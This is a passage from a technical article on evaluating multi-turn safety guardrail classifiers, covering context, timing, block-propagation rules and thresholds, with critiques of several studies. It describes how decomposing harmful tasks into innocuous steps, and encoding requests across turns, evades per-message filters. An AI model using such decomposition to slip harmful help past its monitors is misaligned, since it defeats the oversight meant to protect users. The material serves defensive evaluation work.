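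Kothamasu and colleagues designed the steps to be harmless in isolation. To check that they had succeeded, they gave three guardrail classifiers the steps one at a time, without the original task or the neighbouring steps. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.32 percent benign, Qwen3Guard 96.51 percent and Granite Guardian 97.00 percent. These high rates were the intended result and don't mean the classifiers made mistakes. On a sample of 150 steps, human labels agreed with each classifier's at least 94 percent of the time.

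Six of the seven agents refused at least 88 percent of the tasks when given them whole, but at most 17 percent when given the steps separately. They fully completed between 43 and 68 percent of the tasks in steps. A filter that scores each message alone would pass nearly all of that material, and a better classifier wouldn't help much, because no single message contains the evidence of harm.

Kang and colleagues found that most classifiers do better with more context. They tested classifiers on single statements and requests, and on conversations in which the user's intent gradually becomes clear. After they excluded five very weak classifiers, 12 of the remaining 14 had a higher F1 on conversations about code generation, and 13 did on those about cybersecurity. The average improvement was more than 5 percent.

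They attribute this to the surrounding context and the model's responses. The comparison can't separate those two, and it doesn't test the same message with and without its history. The conversations contain more text than the single requests, and their writers meant the intent to become clear. History may help less in transcripts where a user hides the goal.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* defines accumulated risk using two scores for each turn. The first uses the current turn alone, and the second also uses the turns before it. A harmful conversation shows accumulated risk if every turn stays below the threshold on the first score but at least one turn reaches the threshold on the second.

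The paper then tests how well classifiers separate harmful conversations from harmless ones when given the full transcript. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o-mini used as a judge all scored close to 1.0 on synthetic eight-turn conversations. This test set contained paraphrases from a pool of 139 templates, so repeated wording may have made the task easier. On 972 conversations with messages written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 only 0.695. The paper's own classifier, trained only on synthetic data, scored 0.919.

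In the human-written data, the 750 harmful conversations came from a collection of attacks, and the 222 harmless ones came from shared ChatGPT conversations. All had three user turns, so a classifier couldn't separate them by number of turns, but it could still do well by picking up differences in style or topic between the two collections. The results show that near-perfect scores on synthetic data can disappear on other text, but not that Qwen3Guard would be right 99.7 percent of the time on harmful and harmless conversations from one source.

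A high AUROC is also a poor guide to what a filter will block at its default setting, because a classifier that ranks every conversation correctly still blocks nothing if all its scores are below the threshold. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, a larger version of Llama Guard 3 received the history, the query and the response, and still failed to block 99.8 percent of the harmful conversations in time. These tests used different data, so their result doesn't contradict the high AUROC.

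### When leaving out the history makes sense

Some evaluators withhold earlier turns from the judge on purpose. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, simulated conversations with users in psychological crises, based on 18 real cases. They asked GPT-5-mini whether each response made further harm more likely, less likely or neither. They gave it a description of the scenario but not the earlier turns, so that it would rate each turn independently.

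Judges rate each response in isolation because a terrible response at turn 4 may lead them to mark down a harmless one at turn 5. The evaluation would then overstate how often the model behaves badly. However, some responses can't be rated without context. "Yes, tonight would be best" could refer to a dinner or to a suicide plan. The scenario description supplies part of the missing context, but it may also suggest where the conversation is heading.

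A filter that has to catch gradual attacks can't omit the conversation history as easily as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could, since they were rating responses for harm rather than filtering them. One compromise is to include the earlier turns but ask the classifier about the newest message only. Qi and colleagues do this in their prompt for Qwen3Guard, which has a space for the conversation and an instruction to assess only the user's last query. Earlier messages may still affect the score, so it's worth checking how often the classifier flags harmless turns that follow a harmful one.

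The harm labels also need to account for the context that the filter uses. A filter given the conversation history may correctly block the last step of a task like those in DecompBench. If the judge is given only that step and labels it harmless, the evaluation records a false block. When harm can build up over several turns, the judge needs the history too, or the evaluation needs a separate label for the whole conversation.

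### Using only text that existed at the time

A live filter has to decide about turn 3 before turn 4 exists. The score for turn t may therefore use only text up to and including turn t. Shen and colleagues define TurnGate's input this way. In slightly simplified notation:

x(t) = (q(1), r(1), …, q(t−1), r(t−1), q(t), r(t))

Here q is a query and r is a response. A filter that blocks queries before the chat model answers must also leave out r(t).

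This rule is easy to break with stored transcripts because the file contains the whole conversation. The table below adds two more sets of invented scores for the responses in the running example. For the third column, the classifier reads everything up to that turn. For the fourth, it reads the complete conversation once, and the evaluator assigns that score to every turn.

| Turn | Response alone | Text up to this turn | Full transcript | Harm judge |
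|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.70 | harmless |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.70 | harmless |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.70 | harmless |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 | harmful |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.70 | harmful |

*Invented example: three ways to score the same five responses.*

At a threshold of 0.6, scoring the responses alone flags nothing. Scoring them with the earlier text flags turn 5, one of the two harmful responses. A live filter could also benefit from this context. Scoring the full transcript flags all five turns, including both harmful responses, but turn 4 reaches the threshold only because of turn 5. The first turn is also flagged, although nothing suspicious had happened yet.

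A score for the full transcript is fine for other purposes, such as reviewing accounts after conversations have ended. The guardrail results in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* are based on full-transcript scores. The paper notes that these methods don't show how many turns pass before detection, so an evaluator can't tell from the results which responses would have reached the user.

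Later turns can also affect the scores of earlier ones indirectly. This can happen when an evaluator shortens a long conversation by giving the classifier a summary of all of it, or rescales the scores within each conversation so that the highest becomes 1. A simple test is to cut some transcripts after turn 3 and score them again. If the score for any of the first three turns changes by more than the classifier's normal variation between runs, later text is affecting it.

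Scoring each turn together with all the turns before it takes more computation than scoring each turn alone. For a five-turn conversation, the classifier reads one turn, then two, then three and so on, for a total of 15 turns of text instead of 5. For twenty turns, the total is 210 instead of 20. Reusing the computation for the earlier turns, which are the same each time, can reduce this a lot. Long conversations may also exceed the classifier's input limit, and the evaluator must then make sure the software drops the oldest messages and keeps the one being scored.

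The same problem can arise within a single response. Many services show the response to the user while the model is still writing it, so a live filter has to score unfinished text. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, for instance, bases each label only on the tokens generated so far. A classifier that runs on the complete response has more evidence, but it matches a live service only if the service also withholds the response until then.

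Cunningham and colleagues trained a classifier that reads the chat model's internal activity as it writes. Their training labels described whole exchanges, so if two exchanges started with the same harmless words and only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. They changed the training to give little weight to parts the classifier scores as harmless, so it can score the opening low and raise the score once the harmful part begins.

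Their offline test also shows why the position of a flag matters. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the response at any point, but judged harm on the complete response. They say this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. If a 400-token set of instructions is first flagged at token 350, the user of a streaming service has already read most of it. An evaluator of such a service should record the position of the first flag and have the judge assess the text before it.

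## Deciding what a flagged turn blocks

The reported result depends on the block-propagation rule as well as the turns' scores. With the same scores and threshold, the count of harmful responses a user received can be two under one rule and zero under another.

### Three rules and the first flagged turn

Let s(t) be the score of turn t and θ the threshold. The first flagged turn, f, is the earliest turn whose score reaches the threshold:

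f = min { t : s(t) ≥ θ }

If no turn reaches the threshold, f is infinite. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) uses the same convention for a detector that raises an alert partway through a conversation.

| Rule | Blocks turn t if | Score that has to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-only | s(t) ≥ θ | The turn's own score |
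| Carry-forward | t ≥ f | The highest score up to and including turn t |
| Whole-dialogue | f is finite | The highest score anywhere in the conversation |

*The three block-propagation rules.*

Carry-forward blocks every turn that turn-only blocks, and whole-dialogue blocks every turn that carry-forward blocks. Moving to a broader rule therefore cannot increase delivered harm or reduce false blocks, however good or bad the classifier is. Under whole-dialogue, whether turn 1 is blocked can depend on the score of turn 5, so a live filter could not apply that rule.

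*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) defines a halting rule equivalent to carry-forward. Its formula gives the last response shown to the user, which is turn f − 1, and the conversation ends when the score falls to the threshold rather than when it rises to it. Anyone who copies the formula should check both conventions, because an error of one turn adds or removes a response in every flagged conversation.

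### What a service does after a flag

The turn-only rule represents a service that withholds one reply and lets the conversation continue. AWS describes a filter that can work this way. If a response violates the configured policies, the filter replaces it with a preset message or masks the sensitive information. The carry-forward rule represents a service that closes the conversation.

The whole-dialogue rule represents a session discarded before anyone uses it, such as a synthetic conversation that a developer removes from a training set. It fits a banned user less well, because the user has already read everything before the ban. After a high-confidence policy violation, for example, OpenAI can block a user's identifier, and all future GPT-5 requests with that identifier return an error. Such a ban is closer to carry-forward extended to later conversations. If a customer has not given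 each end user an identifier, OpenAI may respond to suspicious cybersecurity activity by temporarily revoking the whole organisation's access to certain models, which also affects other people.

In some services, what a flagged turn blocks depends on how the application handles the conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, once a request triggers a classifier, refusals continue until the developer removes or rephrases the turn responsible, or clears the history. An application that leaves the history unchanged behaves like carry-forward. One that removes the turn behaves more like turn-only, except that the chat model answers later queries without the removed turn in its context.

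When a response from Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 is blocked in the Claude apps, an Opus model tries again by default and stays in place unless the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that, if automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses until the user edits the message or sends it to a less capable model. None of the three rules covers a reply from a second model. To estimate the safety of the apps with this switching, an evaluator would also have to generate and judge the Opus responses.

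### The same flag under each rule

In the running example, a threshold of 0.6 flags only turn 3, whose query scored 0.62. The harm judge rated the response to that query harmless and the responses at turns 4 and 5 harmful. The lower half of the table uses the earlier scores, for which the classifier scored each response together with all the text before it. Those scores first reach 0.6 at turn 5, one turn after the first harmful response.

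| Scores | Rule | Turns blocked | Harmful responses delivered | Harmless responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of query and response (f = 3) | Turn-only | 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| | Carry-forward | 3, 4, 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| | Whole-dialogue | all | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Response with earlier text (f = 5) | Turn-only | 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| | Carry-forward | 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| | Whole-dialogue | all | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

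*The running example at a threshold of 0.6.*

With the flag at turn 3, the turn-only rule lets both harmful responses through, while carry-forward blocks them. The classifier's scores are the same under both rules. It scored turns 4 and 5 at 0.55 and 0.48, too low for a flag, and under carry-forward the evaluator could have skipped scoring them. Carry-forward counts both harmful responses as blocked because the classifier flagged an earlier query that had a harmless answer.

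That credit may be fair if the service actually closes conversations, and turn 3 may be where the user's aim became visible. But the result then measures the policy of closing conversations as much as the classifier's ability to recognise harm. For example, a classifier that flags 10 percent of turns at random stops 10 percent of harmful responses under turn-only, wherever they occur. Under carry-forward, it stops 34 percent of those at turn 4 and 41 percent of those at turn 5, because an earlier random flag has often already closed the conversation. It blocks harmless turns at those positions just as often, so testing it on a matched set of harmless conversations would show that it can't tell harmful turns from harmless ones.

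An evaluator can separate the two effects by reporting how many blocked harmful responses came from turns that reached the threshold themselves. In the example, carry-forward blocks two harmful responses, both from turns that scored below the threshold.

Carry-forward also affects any chart of blocking by turn, because a conversation counts as blocked at turn t if any turn up to and including t was flagged. If all conversations are equally long, the share blocked can't fall as t increases. Hida and colleagues used this rule and found that their filter blocked a larger share of later turns, but that rise alone doesn't show that later turns scored higher. A better measure is the share of previously unflagged conversations that are flagged at each turn.

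Whole-dialogue blocking can hide harm that has already happened. When the flag is at turn 5, the user has already read the harmful response at turn 4. That response counts as delivered under turn-only and carry-forward blocking, but whole-dialogue blocking removes it from the count.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this error by including timing in their definition of success. If h is the turn with the first harmful response, their guard succeeds only if f ≤ h. In the running example h is 4, so the guard succeeds if it first flags turn 3 and fails if it first flags turn 5. The criterion doesn't penalise stopping too early, and they note that a guard that ends every conversation before the first reply meets it perfectly.

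Finding h requires a harm label for each response. For each unsafe conversation, Liao and colleagues took the earliest turn that their judge cited as evidence. They used these turns to train their own classifier, CompanionGuard, and discarded everything after them. The resulting examples cover how a conversation first becomes harmful, which suits carry-forward, where only the first flag matters. Under turn-only, the classifier must also flag later harmful turns, such as a harmful turn 5 that follows a harmful turn 4, and the training examples include none of these.

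### A flag on the query or on the response

A flag on the query means the user gets no answer, while a flag on the response means the service withheld an answer the model had written. In post-hoc filtering, the stored transcript contains a response in both cases, so the evaluator has to count the response as blocked even when only the query was flagged. In the running example, someone who applied the flag at turn 3 only to the query would count the response as delivered and miss the false block.

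The choice also affects whether a block counts as on time. Zhang and colleagues define one setting in which the guard decides after the model has written its response, and another in which it decides from the new query and the earlier turns. The second setting avoids generating a response that may be unsafe, but it requires the guard to stop the conversation by the first malicious query, which may come before the first harmful response. If the query at turn 3 of the running example was malicious, a filter that first fires at turn 4 is late by the query standard, even though it is on time by the response standard.

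If the service shows each response before the classifier has checked it, the user has already read a response by the time it is flagged, and blocking starts at turn f + 1. In the running example, a classifier that scores only responses first flags one at turn 4 with a threshold of 0.5. Carry-forward then blocks both harmful responses if the service waits for the check, and only the second if it doesn't.

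### Deleting turns or writing in a refusal

If the evaluator only removes blocked turns and keeps the existing harm labels, the number of harmful responses cannot rise. Replacing blocked turns with refusals and judging the transcript again is closer to what a user would see, but the result also depends on how the judge treats the inserted text.

In the HRGuard experiments, Tan and colleagues inserted a fixed refusal that declines to help with manipulation and offers help with respectful communication, boundary-setting or safety. For the chat model Llama-3.2-3B, the share of dialogues with protective guidance rose from 44.5 to 93.6 percent after the offline Postgate filter. In the half of the dialogues where the user was a potential victim, the share barely changed, from 88.2 to 87.4 percent. In the other half, where the user was an attacker, it must therefore have risen from about 1 percent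 to almost 100. Nearly all of that increase comes from the filter's own refusal text, since the chat model wrote nothing new.

With a different judge, Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of replacement appeared to make the chat models more harmful. The average rate of harmful compliance rose from 50.2 percent in the raw transcripts to 70.4 percent after Postgate. Tan and colleagues attribute the rise to the judge's calibration, because it often labelled refusals as harmful assistance. An evaluator can test for this beforehand by giving the judge transcripts that contain only the fixed refusal.

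### Counting an attack as blocked after any flag

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) used an early version of the whole-dialogue rule, counting an attack as blocked if the guardrail flagged any message. Their attacks replaced the key words of a harmful request with unrelated words and told the chat model how to decode it. The single-turn version put everything in one message. The multi-turn version gave each word pair its own message and put the coded request last, so an attack with nine word pairs took 12 messages.

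They tested NeMo Guardrails, an existing guardrail system, and their own judge on these messages. Their judge, using GPT-4, missed 14.1 percent of the single-turn attacks, and NeMo missed 51.8 percent. Neither missed any of the multi-turn attacks. Splitting up an attack is meant to hide it, but under this rule it also gives the guardrail more chances to block, possibly including a message that pairs a meaningless word with "bomb". The results can't show how much of the drop in missed attacks came from these extra chances.

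NeMo blocked every attack, but this meant little because, with GPT-4, it also flagged 96.1 percent of harmless conversations built in the same way. The judge flagged 2.1 percent of those conversations, but it flagged 35.7 percent of conversations in which a harmless request contained toxic words, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse.

The rule could not hide earlier harm in this experiment, because the chat model could not answer the coded request until the last message. Any flag on a user message therefore came before any harmful answer. The flag would come too late in a conversation where the model gives harmful help at turn 2 and the classifier first fires at turn 5.

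Researchers still use the rule to detect attacks. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tests two strategies on 2,400 conversations. One strategy scores each turn separately and flags the conversation if any turn looks malicious. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a conversation contains an attack, but the detection rate doesn't measure the share of harmful responses kept from users.

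### HRGuard's gate and its results

Tan and colleagues built 1,000 dialogues, half of which state the request directly and half of which paraphrase it. The attackers' requests become more practical over the five turns, ending with a request for a finished message or plan. Eight chat models responded to these user messages.

HRGuard's Postgate uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, to label each response for features of manipulation. Each feature has a weight. Financial grooming adds 5 points, scheduled follow-up messages add 3 and emotional manipulation adds 2, while protective advice subtracts 1 and a safe refusal subtracts 4. The sum is the turn's risk, r(t). A cumulative score also keeps 85 percent of its value from the previous turn:

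c(t) = max(0, 0.85 × c(t−1) + r(t))

The gate fires if a turn's risk r(t) reaches 5, if the cumulative score c(t) reaches 6, or if the labels match one of several severe patterns. For example, three turns with a risk of 2.5 each give cumulative scores of 2.5, 4.6 and 6.4, so the gate fires at the third turn even though no single turn's risk is close to 5.

The cumulative score carries evidence forward, but it doesn't keep a conversation blocked. If the model refuses at the fourth turn, the score falls to about 1.5, and a gate that blocks only flagged turns would let the conversation resume. In HRGuard, once Postgate fires, it replaces the triggering response with the fixed refusal and drops all later turns. In one published dialogue, an attacker wants a series of messages that will keep a lonely person thinking about them. The gate fires at turn 4, when the model writes a timed sequence,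 and drops turn 5 regardless of what it contains.

| Chat model | No filter | Postgate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91.6% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 71.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 88.2% | 0.6% |
| Average | 78.9% | 10.1% |

*Attackers' dialogues with harmful compliance in the HRGuard experiments, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.*

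Seven of the eight models have rates between 0 and 0.6 percent, with an average of about 0.2. Qwen2.5-14B is as harmful with the gate as without it, and it raises the average for all eight to 10.1 percent, which is not close to any single model's rate.

Tan and colleagues report that this failure disappears when they combine Postgate with a safety prompt or with Pregate, their live filter. The only explanation they suggest is that Postgate may be sensitive to the source transcript or the turn-scoring pipeline. Their other results suggest that it had some effect. Victims' dialogues bypass Postgate, so it can fire on at most about 50 percent of any model's dialogues. If it had never fired for Qwen2.5-14B, the average firing rate over eight models could not have exceeded 43.75 percent, but they report 48.5 percent. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge, harmful compliance for Qwen2.5-14B fell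 from 31.7 to 0.2 percent of all dialogues.

The simplest explanation is that, for this model, GPT-4o-mini was mistakenly given transcripts without the gate's changes. Only the stored transcripts could confirm that. The Gemma results also suggest a mix-up. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v4-flash give identical results for Gemma on all three measures, to the decimal, both without a filter and with Postgate. On the other models' raw transcripts, the two judges' harm rates differ by about 5 to 8 points.

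Even without this anomaly, the near-zero rates may be too low. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the turns for the gate and judged the final transcripts, so the filter and the judge probably miss some of the same harmful content. Average harmful compliance across all dialogues still fell with two other judges, from 34.8 to 1.3 percent with DeepSeek-v4-flash and from 8.9 to 0.9 percent with Qwen2.5-7B.

The gate also fired on 48.5 percent of all dialogues, which works out to about 97 percent of the attackers' dialogues. The judge found harmful compliance in only 78.9 percent of the attackers' raw transcripts, so at least 18 percent of their dialogues triggered the gate even though the judge found no harmful compliance in them. On average, the first trigger came at turn 1.8, so the gate usually dropped three of the five turns.

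The human check can't show whether harm reached the user before the gate fired, because the two annotators who labelled its 160 items judged only the last response in each transcript. If the gate fired, that response is the fixed refusal. The threshold tests also miss earlier harm because they count any triggered dialogue as a refusal, which amounts to applying the whole-dialogue rule. For DeepSeek-v4-pro, they give an attacker harm rate of 0.0 percent, compared with 0.4 percent when the judge assessed the filtered transcripts. The difference is small because the gate fires early. Counting dialogues this way could understate harm much more for a filter that fired at turn 4 or 5.

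### What the comparison with other guards measures

Tan and colleagues compared Postgate with the three general-purpose guards on four chat models. Across all dialogues, harmful compliance averaged 41.2 percent without a filter, 40.2 percent with ShieldGemma, 38.8 percent with Qwen3Guard, 26.8 percent with Llama Guard and 2.0 percent with Postgate. The other guards replaced only the turns they flagged, while Postgate dropped everything after its first trigger.

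This difference matters a lot when a single harmful response makes a dialogue count as harmful. Suppose a dialogue contains four harmful responses. The classifier has an independent 70 percent chance of catching each one and flags nothing else. Under turn-only, it has to catch all four to keep harm from the user, and succeeds 24 percent of the time. Under carry-forward, it only has to catch the first, and succeeds 70 percent of the time. Under whole-dialogue, catching any of the four is enough, and the reported success rate is 99 percent.

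The gap between Postgate and the other three guards therefore reflects at least three differences. Postgate's classifier was designed to detect relationship manipulation, it applied the propagation rule, and it had information about which users were victims, which the other guards lacked, and skipped their dialogues.

Telling the gate the user's role probably explains little of the gap in harm. When Tan and colleagues reran the gate without the role for two chat models, it missed no more attacks than before. But it wrongly blocked 7.6 percent of the victims' dialogues for Llama-3.2-3B and 5.2 percent for DeepSeek-v4-pro, whereas it had blocked none of them when given the role.

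The cumulative score also seems to matter little on these dialogues. A version of the gate that used only the current turn's risk fired on the same share of dialogues as the full version for all four models tested. The attackers' turns typically scored around 13 to 15, far above the threshold of 5, so a single turn was usually enough to trigger the gate. That leaves the classifier and the propagation rule as the main candidates, and the published results can't separate their effects.

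Rerunning the filters on the stored transcripts could separate the effect of the blocking rule from that of the classifier without generating new conversations. The rerun would apply turn-only and carry-forward to all four filters, with and without the exemption for victims, for a total of 16 configurations per chat model. Comparing Llama Guard under the two rules would show the effect of the rule. Comparing Llama Guard with Postgate under carry-forward, with neither using the user's role, would show the effect of the classifier. Running HRGuard under turn-only would also require deciding whether a blocked response still adds to the cumulative score.

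If the judge first labelled every raw response separately, the rerun would need no further judging, and the wording of the fixed refusal would no longer affect the result.

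## Setting the blocking threshold

With the scores and block-propagation rule fixed, the threshold determines which turns the filter blocks. Hida and colleagues used 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the typical cutoff for applying a single-turn classifier to each turn of a conversation. Zhang and colleagues also call this value uncalibrated, since it isn't chosen to achieve a particular rate of missed attacks or false blocks.

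### Why 0.5 has no fixed meaning

A ShieldGemma score of 0.5 means only that the model gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability. If the classifier were calibrated, about half of all texts scoring near 0.5 would be harmful. Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps.

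*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several guardrail classifiers on this measure. Its own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average error, 0.0875, which means its confidence was off by almost nine percentage points on average. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at telling harmful from harmless text, but their confidence was less reliable. Qwen3Guard also made substantially more errors with over 90 percent confidence. If such an error is a harmful text with a score below 0.1, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 won't catch it.

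The same score can also mean different things depending on where the text came from. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine classifiers on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident, were poorly calibrated under jailbreak attacks, and varied in reliability with the model that had written the response. An evaluator who compares several chat models behind one filter may therefore hold some to a stricter standard than others, even at the same threshold.

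One remedy they tested is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a positive constant fitted on labelled data. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so it doesn't change, and all other scores stay on the same side of 0.5. Temperature scaling can make two-way scores more accurate as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.5 will flag the same texts as before.

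A calibrated score also depends on how common harm is. If a text is equally typical of harmful and harmless conversations, its chance of being harmful is 50 percent in a test set that is half harmful, but 1 percent in traffic where one conversation in a hundred is harmful.

### Sweeping the threshold

A threshold sweep uses the stored scores to recalculate the results at every possible threshold. In the running example, the turn scores are 0.05, 0.20, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48, and the harmful responses are at turns 4 and 5.

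| Threshold | Turns flagged | Harmful responses delivered, turn-only | Harmful responses delivered, carry-forward | Harmless turns blocked, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | all | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.20 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.48 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 0.48, up to 0.55 | 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 0.55, up to 0.62 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 0.62 | none | 2 | 2 | 0 |

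*A full threshold sweep of the running example.*

The carry-forward rule blocks both harmful responses at thresholds up to 0.62 and neither above that, because both blocks depend on the flag at turn 3. The turn-only rule lets one harmful response through above 0.48 and both above 0.55.

The results change only at thresholds equal to one of the scores, so the evaluator doesn't need to guess which thresholds to test. For carry-forward, the evaluator lists the highest score so far at each harmful response and the highest score in each harmless conversation. Sorting the two lists shows which harmful responses are missed and which harmless conversations are interrupted at every threshold.

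How much the results change with the threshold depends heavily on which texts are tested. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question written by the developer, on single prompts rather than conversations. The harmful prompts came from two collections, AdvBench, where the average score was 0.98, and XSTest, where it was 0.87. Moving the threshold barely affected how many of the AdvBench prompts got an answer, but it had a large effect on the XSTest prompts. An evaluator who tried different thresholds only on AdvBench would conclude that the choice hardly matters.

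XSTest also includes harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary. A question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and one about sniping a local politician scored 0.47, so no threshold can pass the first and block the second.

The names of filter settings can also mislead, so it's worth checking which one is stricter. In Abdulkadir (2025), *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, the "mild" filter blocks at 0.5 and the "strict" one at 0.8, although the higher threshold blocks less. If both filters had been applied to the same stored responses, raising the threshold could not have reduced the number of successful attacks. But Abdulkadir generated new responses for each setting. On one set of 50 malware prompts, with no other safeguards, 44 percent of the attacks succeeded with the mild filter and 38 percent with the strict one. This difference of three prompts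 seems to support the names, but it is probably chance.

### How errors add up over a conversation

If a classifier wrongly flags each harmless turn with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it interrupts a harmless conversation of T turns is:

P(interrupted) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If the classifier falsely flags 1 percent of harmless turns, a harmless 20-turn conversation has a 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2 percent, chance of at least one false flag. The turn-only rule blocks 1 percent of harmless turns. The carry-forward rule blocks 9.9 percent, which is the average of 1 − 0.99^t for t from 1 to 20. The whole-dialogue rule blocks 18.2 percent.

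Working backwards, a limit of B on the share of conversations interrupted requires a rate per turn of:

p = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/T)

To interrupt at most 1 percent of harmless 20-turn conversations, the classifier can wrongly flag only about 0.05 percent of turns, or one in 2,000. A few hundred harmless turns are too few to test whether a classifier meets that standard.

The same arithmetic makes a weak classifier look strong. A classifier that flags 20 percent of turns in harmful conversations will flag at least one turn in 89 percent of those that last ten turns. But if the first harmful response comes at turn 4, only 59 percent of those conversations will have been flagged by then. An evaluation that reported 89 percent detection would include many conversations flagged too late to block that response.

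These calculations assume that flags on different turns are independent, which is rarely realistic. A harmless conversation about medication or a crime novel may trigger the classifier repeatedly, while one about train times never does. Suppose 5 percent of harmless conversations have a false-flag rate of 20 percent a turn and the rest have none. The average is still 1 percent a turn, but the filter interrupts 4.9 percent of 20-turn conversations instead of 18.2 percent, and carry-forward loses 4.0 percent of turns instead of 9.9 percent. However, the filter interrupts nearly all of the conversations in that 5 percent.

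If a classifier falsely flags an average of 1 percent of turns, it can interrupt between 1 and 20 percent of 20-turn conversations. The share is 1 percent if false flags always fill whole conversations and 20 percent if no two ever fall in the same conversation. If false flags are independent across turns, the share is about 18 percent.

Correlation between turns reduces detection. If the classifier flags 40 percent of turns in half of the harmful conversations and none in the other half, the average is again 20 percent. But it flags only 50 percent of ten-turn conversations instead of 89 percent, because more turns don't help with an attack the classifier can't recognise. Evaluators should therefore count interrupted and detected conversations directly in the transcripts. The formula is useful mainly for planning, or for checking a study that reports only rates per turn.

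### False blocks on unusual and sensitive conversations

In the word-substitution tests described earlier, NeMo Guardrails running on GPT-4 falsely blocked 96.1 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rate depended heavily on the underlying model. With GPT-3.5, NeMo blocked none of the same harmless conversations, but it missed 45.5 percent of the attacks when it read each message alone and 62.2 percent when it also read the history. NeMo gave yes-or-no answers, so the evaluators had no score on which to set a different threshold.

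The whole-dialogue rule helps explain the high figure, since a guard with an independent 24 percent chance of wrongly flagging each message would block 96 percent of 12-message conversations. The coded wording probably mattered too, because the guard's instructions said that messages should not contain garbled language. NeMo with GPT-4 blocked nearly the same share, 95.6 percent, of harmless conversations that included toxic words, which suggests that it was reacting more to the encoding than to the topic. The figure therefore doesn't predict how often the guard would wrongly block people who write normally.

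Conversations about mental health are a more realistic test. For *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), ten clinical psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot. Three other psychologists labelled each user message in 67 of these conversations as safe or as showing a risk of harm to the user or others. Messages about depression, past trauma or "drowning in work" counted as safe if they showed no imminent risk. Of the 1,134 user messages, 3.7 percent were unsafe.

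Farinhas and colleagues built two classifiers for this setting and compared them with general-purpose ones. They set each threshold to give the classifier a fixed recall, the share of unsafe messages it catches.

| Classifier | Safe messages flagged at 90% recall | Safe messages flagged at 95% recall | Harmless 17-turn conversations interrupted at 90% recall, if flags are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
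| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% | 41% |
| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 5.5% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.8% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 13.3% | 77% |

*False flags on mental health conversations. The last column applies the independence formula to the rates per message.*

The conversations averaged 16.9 user turns, so even the best classifier could interrupt about two in five harmless ones. The true share depends on how the errors are spread across conversations. At 90 percent recall, MindGuard 8B wrongly flagged about 34 messages, which could all come from two or three conversations or from 34 different ones. It also correctly flagged about 38 unsafe messages, so almost half of its flags were false.

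The test set contained only about 42 unsafe messages, so going from 90 to 95 percent recall means catching two more. The false-flag rates at 95 percent recall therefore depend on how a few difficult messages scored. The thresholds were also set on the same messages used to measure the results, so these rates are fair for comparing classifiers but don't predict the rates on new conversations.

Farinhas and colleagues point out that a coding assistant can safely refuse to write malicious code, but cutting off a distressed person can itself be a safety failure. In their system-level tests, a flag triggered an instruction for the chatbot to respond to the risk, without blocking the user. A service can tolerate more false flags with this response than with carry-forward.

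### A budget for false blocks

One way to choose a threshold is to decide how many harmless conversations the filter may interrupt, then use the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary traffic.

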